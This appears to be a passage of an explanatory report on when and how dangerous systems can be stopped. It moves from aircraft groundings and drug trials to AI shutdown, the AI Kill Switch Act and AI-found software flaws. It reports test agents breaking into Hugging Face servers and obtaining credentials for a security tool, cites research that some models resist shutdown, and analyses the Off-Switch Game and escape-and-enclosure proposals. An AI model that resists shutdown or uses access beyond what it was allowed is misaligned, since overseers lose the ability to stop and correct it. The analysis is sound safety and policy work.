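China's aviation regulator was the first major one to ground the Boeing 737 MAX 8, about 19 hours after the second crash and before a cause had been proven. It said it acted because both aircraft were newly delivered and had crashed during take-off, as quoted in DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). FlightGlobal notes that people could at first attribute the decision to politics, but that this became harder as other regulators did the same.

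The United States kept the aircraft flying for two more days. Some FAA engineers had wanted to ground it sooner, but senior officials, who wanted better data, overruled them, according to a later inspector general's investigation reported by AP (2023). AVweb, quoting the same investigation, adds that early information suggested MCAS might not have been involved. The officials changed their minds after wreckage and satellite tracking showed similarities between the crashes.

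The officials' scientific question was reasonable, but they could have grounded the fleet while they answered it. Suppose a typical modern jet has one fatal crash in 5 million flights, and a new model has two in its first 500,000. If the new model were as safe as the others, the chance of at least two crashes in that many flights would be only about 1 in 200. This would not prove a design fault, because with many models in service, one may have this many crashes by chance. It would still be a strong reason to stop flying the new model until investigators knew more.

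The FAA had missed a better opportunity after the first crash. In December 2018, it estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on a fix, relying on pilots to respond correctly.

The eventual order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), let aircraft already in the air finish their flights but not take off again. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing billions of dollars, but passengers had other ways to travel. ch-aviation (2019) counted 339 aircraft of the main version in service worldwide, a small fraction of all airliners. Grounding every jet for as long would have been far harder.

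### When to stop a drug trial

Researchers can stop a trial by no longer giving patients the drug, but they need to distinguish harm caused by the drug from chance. The independent committee that oversees a large trial usually examines the results at planned intervals. Unlike the doctors treating the patients, it can see who received the drug.

Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, one taking a drug and the other a placebo, and ten patients have heart attacks. If the drug makes no difference, each heart attack is equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance that nine or more would be in the drug group is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. A committee that saw nine of the ten in the drug group would have good reason to consider stopping the trial.

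Looking at the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a committee applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. One common rule, devised by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, makes the first of five checks so strict that a result due to chance alone would pass it only about 5 times in a million, while the last check is close to an ordinary test.

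Committees often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Stopping too early may delay a useful treatment, but continuing to give volunteers a dangerous drug injures them.

An American trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s shows how valuable these checks can be. Doctors had been prescribing encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death. The researchers stopped testing the two drugs early, in 1989. Although the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, they more than doubled the death rate. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

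### Giving a new drug to one person first

The first trial of a drug in people needs a different safeguard, because a severe reaction may come within hours. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and immune diseases. The dose was 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated. Within 90 minutes, all six were having a violent immune reaction. Their organs later began to fail, but they survived after intensive care.

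Staff had given the doses about ten minutes apart, so they had treated all or nearly all of the men before it was clear that the first was seriously ill. European regulators have since recommended *staggered dosing*, in which researchers treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next. A 24-hour wait would probably have limited the TGN1412 injuries to one man.

Staggered dosing works only if the reaction appears between doses and the staff giving the next dose hear about it. In a French trial in January 2016, volunteers took an experimental drug for several days. One went to hospital on the evening of 10 January, but staff gave the others in his group another dose the next morning. He later died, and several of the others developed neurological symptoms.

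### Holds and recalls

The FDA can order a *clinical hold*, which stops a company from starting a trial or giving the drug to more people. Stopping a drug already on sale usually takes longer. Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily, often at the FDA's request. The government can suspend a drug's approval immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, and it did so in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a deadly build-up of acid in the blood.

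A recall can stop pharmacies from selling a drug, but patients may still have it at home. Batch numbers help companies recall only the affected packages when the problem is contamination. If the drug itself is dangerous, doctors have to find everyone taking it and choose another treatment. Some patients cannot stop immediately. Suddenly giving up certain epilepsy drugs, for example, can cause seizures, so the dose has to be reduced gradually.

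### The conditions for a shutdown that works

These cases suggest six conditions. Failing to meet even one of them can make a shutdown useless or harmful:

1. **A safe state exists, and people can reach it in time.** A scram that takes three seconds is of little use against a surge that takes one.
2. **The switch is independent of what it stops.** A fault or an attacker that disables the machine's ordinary controls should not be able to disable the shutdown system too.
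3. **Someone tests the whole route from sensor to stop.** At Salem, pressing the manual button would have opened the breakers and given no hint that the automatic device had jammed.
4. **Someone has the authority to stop before the cause is certain.** That person also needs to receive the warning and know that colleagues will not overrule a reasonable decision.
5. **Someone manages the hazard that remains.** This may require power, cooling, staff or medicine for long after the shutdown.
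6. **Stopping is affordable.** Otherwise, the people with authority will have a strong reason to wait.

The conditions can conflict. A connection that makes a safety system easier to test may also let an attacker in. Allowing more people to order a shutdown will probably lead to more unnecessary ones, which makes stopping more expensive. Two-out-of-four logic is a good compromise for sensors, but a company that required two executives to agree could lose time if one was asleep.

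Whether something can be shut down without causing serious harm depends partly on preparations made before the emergency. In early 2008, American patients were having severe reactions to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner that hospitals need for surgery and kidney dialysis. The manufacturer Baxter supplied about half the country's heparin. It stopped production but at first left much of its stock available, because the FDA feared that a full recall would cause a dangerous shortage. Baxter recalled nearly all of its remaining heparin products at the end of February, once another manufacturer could meet hospitals' needs.

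## Whether an AI system can be shut down

An AI model does nothing unless a computer is running it, so in one way it is easier to stop than a reactor or an airliner. Chips stop producing heat soon after they stop calculating, so there is no equivalent of a reactor's decay heat after a shutdown. The hard parts are reaching every computer that runs the model, undoing what it has already done, and coping without it.

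### From one task to every copy

A company can stop a single agent within seconds by ending the program that runs it, but this is not always safe. An agent stopped while paying a company's staff might have paid half of them and left no record of which half. Database engineers avoid this problem by grouping changes so that the system either completes them all or cancels them all, but emails and payments to other companies are harder to undo.

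The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could stop them there. By then, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Stopping the agents could not undo the downloads, and any credentials they had found would keep working until somebody replaced them.

OpenAI's report also describes two shutdown tools that the company was still developing. One would let staff find and halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. The July agents belonged to several runs, so stopping one run would have left the others going. The other tool would end a test automatically if the staff it paged did not respond within a short time, so that agents would not keep running because an engineer slept through a page. Some trains have a similar device, which applies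 the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle.

Neither switch will help if agents can interfere with it. In July, agents obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's security tools, so the new switches need credentials that agents can't reach. OpenAI should also test the automatic switch by having staff deliberately ignore an alert, because a quick manual shutdown can hide a failure of the automatic system, as it did at the Salem nuclear plant.

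If someone misuses a model, the company can suspend their account without affecting other users. This is quick and cheap, but the person may open another account or switch to another company's model.

Withdrawing a model from every customer is a bigger step, although a company that controls the servers can do it in hours. The company's staff and internal agents may keep using the model afterwards. Much of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from a model that OpenAI had never released, so cutting off customers would not have stopped that activity.

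A training run is probably the easiest large thing to stop. Developers regularly save the state of the model and can resume from the last save, so the main cost is delay. Suppose 20,000 chips, each costing $2 an hour to rent, stand idle for two weeks:

20,000 × $2 × 336 hours ≈ $13.4 million

A large AI company could afford that, and the chips could do other work in the meantime. The company would probably worry more about a rival getting ahead.

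Whole data centres are harder to stop, partly because engineers build them to survive a power cut. Cutting the power to a reactor's control rods stops the reaction, but in a data centre batteries and generators take over, so stopping it means disabling those too. The same building may hold a hospital's records or process a bank's payments, so its operator has good reason to hesitate. A popular model also runs in several data centres, and closing one may only move the work to the others.

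Nobody can remotely disable copies of a model's weights that other people hold. A model made up of a trillion numbers takes up about one terabyte at one byte per number, so it fits on a portable drive. Companies that rent out computers could refuse to run the model, and governments could look for the expensive chips it needs. But anyone with a copy and enough chips could ignore an order to shut it down, and no single authority governs all the places where copies might be.

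The leading American companies mostly avoid this problem by not releasing their models' weights. Tech Policy Press notes that these models typically run on servers in the United States, so customers abroad can use them without having a copy. A government that wants to stop such a model would need to contact only a few companies.

### When OpenAI stopped its own work

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused training by trial and reward on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August 2026, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

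A second concern was Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model. OpenAI's safety policy then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Delaying a model before release disrupts less than withdrawing it afterwards, because no customers rely on it yet.

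OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It made the decisions itself, including when the work was safe enough to resume. This shows that a leading company can stop valuable work when it considers the danger serious. In early July, however, OpenAI had restarted its tests within two days of an alert, before it understood what its agents were doing.

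### The June order to Anthropic

The US government forced a much faster shutdown. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received an order to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

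The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading AI companies.

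Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Several less capable models could find the flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to reduce the danger. Anthropic benefits from that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, including two made by OpenAI.

A regulator sometimes has to act before it has proof, as China's did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Anthropic, by contrast, said nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that had led to harm. The argument for the order is that a model can do damage quickly and the government can restore access later, but that argument depends on how much harm a temporary stop does.

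Neither side has put a figure on the effects of the order. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation among the possible effects of government action. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which must have reduced the disruption. But the cybersecurity partners lost Mythos 5, a tool for finding flaws before attackers do, so the order may have left some defenders worse off.

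The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day, 19 days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Fortune (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is a much vaguer condition for restarting than a nuclear operator's safety case.

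The order showed that the government could stop a hosted model within hours. The method was crude, since a restriction on foreigners cut off Americans too. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Lawfare, which published his argument, noted that the government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

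### Why an agent might prevent its own shutdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would try to prevent people from switching it off. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes Russell's example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The machine will fail if someone switches it off on the way ("you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"), so it has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death.

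The same reasoning applies to almost any fixed goal, but only if the machine can plan far enough ahead to identify the switch as an obstacle. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites research finding that some current models resist shutdown when tested.

Russell and three colleagues described a possible remedy in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. In the game, a robot wants to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. The person knows which is true and will switch the robot off if the action is bad:

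Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching itself off: 0

Letting the person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the person will use it only to prevent a loss. This gives the robot an incentive to accept being switched off, which is more dependable than a rule it might find a way around.

The reason disappears if the robot is certain. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once and asking both yield +10, and even a small cost of asking makes acting better. It also disappears if the person makes too many mistakes. Suppose the person sometimes chooses wrongly, stopping good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. With the same values of +10 and −20, the results are:

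| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Error rate at which asking stops being the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +6 | 43% |
| 95% | +8.5 | +9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | +9.7 | +9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | +10 | +10 | 0% |

A robot that is 60% confident should defer even to a rather poor judge, but one that is 99% confident should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 2% of the time. This is a problem for controlling very capable systems, which may be confident about most things and may have good reason to think that people err more often than they do. A confident robot can also be wrong, and it would then override the person when the switch was most needed.

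The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences. Russell's coffee machine already has a known goal of its own, so the person's decision gives it no information relevant to that goal. Developers would first have to train a model to have the right kind of uncertainty about what people want, and they cannot yet check a model's goals by reading its weights.

It would not be enough for an AI system to accept being shut down. Conitzer points out that people must also be able to judge when to switch it off, and must then do so, although they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. That temptation would be strong for a company that earns billions from a model.

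Conitzer explores a stranger remedy, in which the AI's main goal is to be switched off and its useful work comes second. Developers would put the AI inside a fairly weak enclosure with an off switch just outside it, and surround both with a much stronger enclosure. An AI capable enough to worry its developers would escape the weak enclosure and switch itself off, while one that could not escape would do its work. Developers could also set up a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. If the agents in July had had this goal, they might have shut themselves down within a minute of gaining unauthorised internet access.

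The idea resembles a boiler's safety valve, which opens because of the very pressure that makes the boiler dangerous. But an AI might do harm to ensure its own shutdown, for instance by creating other AI systems to help. Developers would have to foresee which abilities were dangerous and ensure that each one let the AI reach the switch. They would also have to take a shutdown seriously. A company could instead keep strengthening the inner enclosure and restarting the AI until it could do damage without escaping. Conitzer offers the proposal as one tool to combine with others.

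### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency shutdowns.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These conditions exempt small firms and universities, but also a company that has built a very capable model and not yet sold it. The department would update the definitions every year and could narrow that gap.

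The sponsors' draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require each company to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts. It would also require the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps could allow a more precise response than the June order to Anthropic.

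The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these incidents had occurred:

- something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage;
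- the system hid an ability, intention or action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Most of these need not involve any harm, so the department could sometimes act early. The last is so broad that it might cover a model that merely misunderstood a request. But the department could not issue an order based only on fear of a future incident. Commerce's June order would probably have failed this test, because it rested on a report that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards.

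A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The department would have to check that the company had carried out the order and explain its decision to Congress. These steps protect against arbitrary orders without delaying the shutdown for a court case.

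Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to obey. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

The bill has an important gap because it counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (*red-teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The Hugging Face break-in began during a structured test, and an unreleased model carried out much of it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out both problems and describes the break-in as the event behind the bill.

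The dates partly explain the mismatch. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, but the sponsors' draft is dated 13 July. On that day the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did not know it. The drafters therefore could not have written the bill with that incident in mind, although the disclosure made it urgent.

The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer might argue that a test no longer counts once agents attack a real company. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text. The reporting exclusion is useful because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in tests without reporting every instance. Congress could keep it for behaviour that stays inside the test and remove it when a system reaches computers its developer has no permission to use.

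At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it.

*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September the Senate blocked a similar proposal, a bill by the Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to install an emergency shutdown. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate is misplaced. He would rather see mandatory monitoring, and says AI systems cannot yet take over computers on their own and escape being switched off.

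The July agents took over parts of other people's computers, but Gates is right that OpenAI could still shut them down. Monitoring would have done more to prevent that break-in than a legal power to shut the agents down, because the government did not know about it either. But a company that detects a dangerous agent still needs a tested way to stop it, and a government may need to act if the company refuses.

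Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act works at a smaller scale. It says that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These people work close to the system and may notice a problem long before an official in Washington could. But an employer's stop button halts only that employer's system, and the same model keeps running elsewhere. The Act also lets the European Commission require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model, which is closer to what Lieu and Moran propose.

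### Stopping a system that has spread

All of these laws rely on whoever controls the system to obey an order. Gruetzemacher considers what governments could do if an AI system were already outside anyone's control. The framework distinguishes accidents from incidents in which the system works against the people trying to stop it.

In an accident, many AI agents might react to one another faster than people could follow, as trading programs can when they drive down a market. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers modelled on those that halt stock exchanges. Companies could install them now. The breakers can stop the interaction quickly and allow an early restart, so a mistaken stop does little harm.

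Shutting down an adversarial system would require a planned series of increasingly strong measures. Authorities might begin by isolating particular computers, then shut down parts of the network or deny the system computing power, and as a last resort cut off electricity. They would also have to remove the system before restoring anything, because it might have left dormant copies on other machines. OpenAI made a small-scale mistake of this kind in early July, when it restarted its tests too soon.

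Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, studied three last-resort options in 2025. Gruetzemacher lists them as specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear explosion far above the ground would produce such a pulse, which can damage electronics and power grids over a very large area.

Each option fails several of the conditions for a good shutdown. An internet shutdown would stop copies of a system from communicating, but a copy on a local computer could keep running and reconnect later. The shutdown would also cut off many of the people trying to respond. An electromagnetic pulse would damage hospitals and water supplies along with data centres, and well-shielded computers might survive it. A specialised AI tool would do less damage if it worked, but it would have to be capable enough to defeat the other system and remain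 under control itself.

Nobody can test the pulse or a worldwide internet shutdown at full scale without causing the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. Governments would also have to agree on when to use them, or one government would have to impose the damage on others. Both measures are mainly useful as a warning against letting a dangerous system spread. Protecting model weights and keeping a working off switch at each data centre would be far cheaper.

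### Depending on a system that may have to stop

A working off switch is useless if people are too afraid of the consequences to use it. Gruetzemacher includes overdependence among the accidental ways to lose control, since people might give up skills and authority until they could no longer agree to turn AI systems off, even if the systems did not resist. For example, a power company that had dismissed the engineers who used to balance the grid might keep a faulty model running because a blackout seemed worse.

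Conitzer's shutdown-seeking AI might work well for years without finding a way to switch itself off, while society came to rely on it for essential services. If it then succeeded, the feature meant to make it safe would cause a disaster. Going back to an older model might help, unless that model could switch itself off in the same way, for example by using a widely published discovery.

Food reserves, backup power and secure supplies of medicine would make a large shutdown less harmful. Gruetzemacher argues that they would also make officials more willing to order one. Hospitals and power companies could also prepare by running for a day without their AI systems, starting with the least critical work. If a hospital's staff could no longer schedule operations by hand, the hospital would find out on a quiet day, while the model was still available.

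Companies can also keep an older model available to customers, which Anthropic's customers found useful in June. This works if only the newest model has the fault. If both models learned the same dangerous behaviour from similar training, the company would have to withdraw both, just as one flooded basement at Fukushima could disable generators meant to back each other up. A hospital that relied on them would then need another company's model, ordinary software, or enough staff who still knew how to do the work.

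## Whether defenders keep pace in computer security and biology

Shutting down one company's model does not stop a criminal who uses another's, so much depends on whether defenders can fix the vulnerabilities that AI helps attackers find. Tabarrok's history suggests that defenders usually catch up eventually, but a hospital also needs to know how long that will take.

### When more effort helps the defender

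In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They concluded that for software, the extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model concerns *zero days*, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds some at random. The attacker can expect to hold:

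zero days = flaws the attacker finds × share of flaws the defender misses

| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's zero days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 × 90% = 9 |
| 30 | 30 × 70% = 21 |
| 50 | 50 × 50% = 25 |
| 70 | 70 × 30% = 21 |
| 90 | 90 × 10% = 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

The attacker does best when each side has found half the flaws. After that, the defender knows about so many that the attacker's further discoveries are mostly useless. Similarly, an army can go round a border wall until it is complete. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany went round it in 1940.

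Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever four conditions hold:

- Full protection at one point stops nearly every attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less investment, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attacker gains almost nothing by failing everywhere, but one success is enough to do damage.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship's interceptors stop 80% of the missiles they are aimed at, 2 out of 10 missiles get through. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 20 out of 100 get through. To prevent this, the ship would need so many interceptors in the air that they would get in one another's way.

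The software model makes two assumptions that matter for AI. It assumes that developers add no new flaws, which overstates defenders' prospects because any update may introduce some. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which may understate defenders' prospects. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw the defender knows about is no longer a zero day. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought the short-term effect of automated tools was ambiguous. In the long run, they expected defenders to benefit if they could find most flaws faster than developers added new ones.

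### Days of exposure

In this model, a flaw stops counting once the defender finds it. In practice, someone still has to write a repair, called a *patch*, and users have to install it. Suppose that once a flaw becomes known, attackers need 2 days to work out how to exploit it and defenders need 30 days to repair it. AI could change the period of exposure in several ways:

Without AI: 30 − 2 = 28 days

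Both sides ten times faster: 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 days

Only the attack ten times faster: 30 − 0.2 = 29.8 days

Only the repair ten times faster: 3 − 2 = 1 day

Attackers who are already fast gain little from becoming faster, so most of the possible speedup is in repair. But faster repair does not guarantee less harm. If AI cuts the exposure from 28 days to 2.8 but also lets attackers hit ten times as many targets a day, they can do as much damage as before.

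Finding flaws faster can even leave software exposed for longer. Suppose a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software can repair 10 flaws a month, and AI tools start reporting 30 a month. After six months, 120 reports are waiting, and the volunteer needs a year to clear them even if no more arrive. Repairing the most dangerous flaws first would help, but only if somebody can identify them.

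### Worms and automated testing tools

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite internet worms as an earlier technology that upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, caused billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, making patching easier and paying outsiders who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

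They also cite automated testing tools such as *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it crash. Other tools work out what input would make a program reach a particular part of its code. These tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders still gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing.

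This is a good precedent for companies that test their own code, but a weaker one for people who have to install the patches. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited about two months later. The worm still disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts because many computers lacked the patch.

Defenders and attackers differ in more than their access to the code. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that computer security favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers. For example, defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens on them, but an attacker can choose when to strike and may need to succeed only once. A summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, gives no single answer on which side AI will help. If AI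 reliably does the work that now overwhelms defenders, they could gain more than attackers, but CSET calls that advantage "far from guaranteed".

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tested these ideas in practice on a large scale in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, and withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

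An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an *exploit*, the code or input that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two abilities separately. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the recent trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found a marked improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

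Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 major organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. But Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier.

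This pattern looks bad for defenders, because exploits are more useful to attackers. But a working exploit also proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who check its reports.

Those people were soon the bottleneck. By 22 May, the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often rely on volunteers. The results for those projects narrowed at each step:

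- The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious.
- Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were serious.
- Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws.
- Maintainers had patched 75 of those.

A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Withholding them is sensible, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but it also makes the company's claims hard to check.

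The figures had improved only slightly about five months into the project. Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared Anthropic's public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic had 26,153 findings by then and had reported less than a tenth of them to maintainers. One of its records listed 202 repairs and another 421, so maintainers had fixed less than 2% of the findings on either count. Many findings are minor or unconfirmed, so the backlog of dangerous flaws is much smaller than the total number of unfixed findings.

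Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool based on a less capable model, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, without having to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to accept the repair. AI can therefore speed up repair as well as discovery, at least where the person who finds the flaw can also change the code.

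### Repairs and attacks in 2026

Repair was already getting slower before Mythos. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, in the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government listed as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. Verizon attributes the slower repairs mainly to the growing number of flaws. For the first time in the study's 19 years, unpatched flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network. The breaches date from November 2024 to October 2025.

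The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a similar problem, with reports of flaws increasing while the capacity to fix them stagnates. Some projects, including curl, have stopped paying outsiders for such reports.

The attack figures are more reassuring. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compared newly published flaws with evidence of real attacks:

| Measure | Earlier period | First half of 2026 |
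|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |
| Exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 29% (2025) | 23% |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 (2025 comparison) | About 200 |

The number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. The number exploited may have grown more slowly because attackers already had more flaws than they could use. But evidence of an attack often appears months later, so the 2026 count of exploited flaws may still rise.

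Verizon's 43 days is shorter than Garrity's 80, but the two studies cover different flaws, so the comparison doesn't show that defenders usually patch in time. Nearly a quarter of the exploited flaws in Garrity's study were already being exploited by the day they were published, and no patching schedule could have prevented those attacks. Half of the organisations or flaws in a study can also have much worse results than the median.

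Garrity also counted 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. This is good evidence that defenders' AI discoveries are not immediately helping criminals. But it is weak evidence of how many flaws criminals find with AI, because they don't publish their discoveries.

According to Recorded Future (2026), most of the AI-assisted attacks seen in the first half of the year improved on existing methods and were not fully autonomous. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was an early exception. These figures each cover at most a few weeks in which the public could use a Mythos-class model, so they are a baseline for later figures.

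Governments have begun to demand faster repairs. In June, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, warned that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. It ordered federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria, including whether the affected system is exposed to the internet and whether attackers can automate the exploit. CyberScoop reports that agencies must repair a flaw within three days if it meets all four criteria. They had 180 days to start meeting the deadlines. Three days would be a large improvement on 43 days, but the order does not bind hospitals, schools or private companies.

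### Who received the head start

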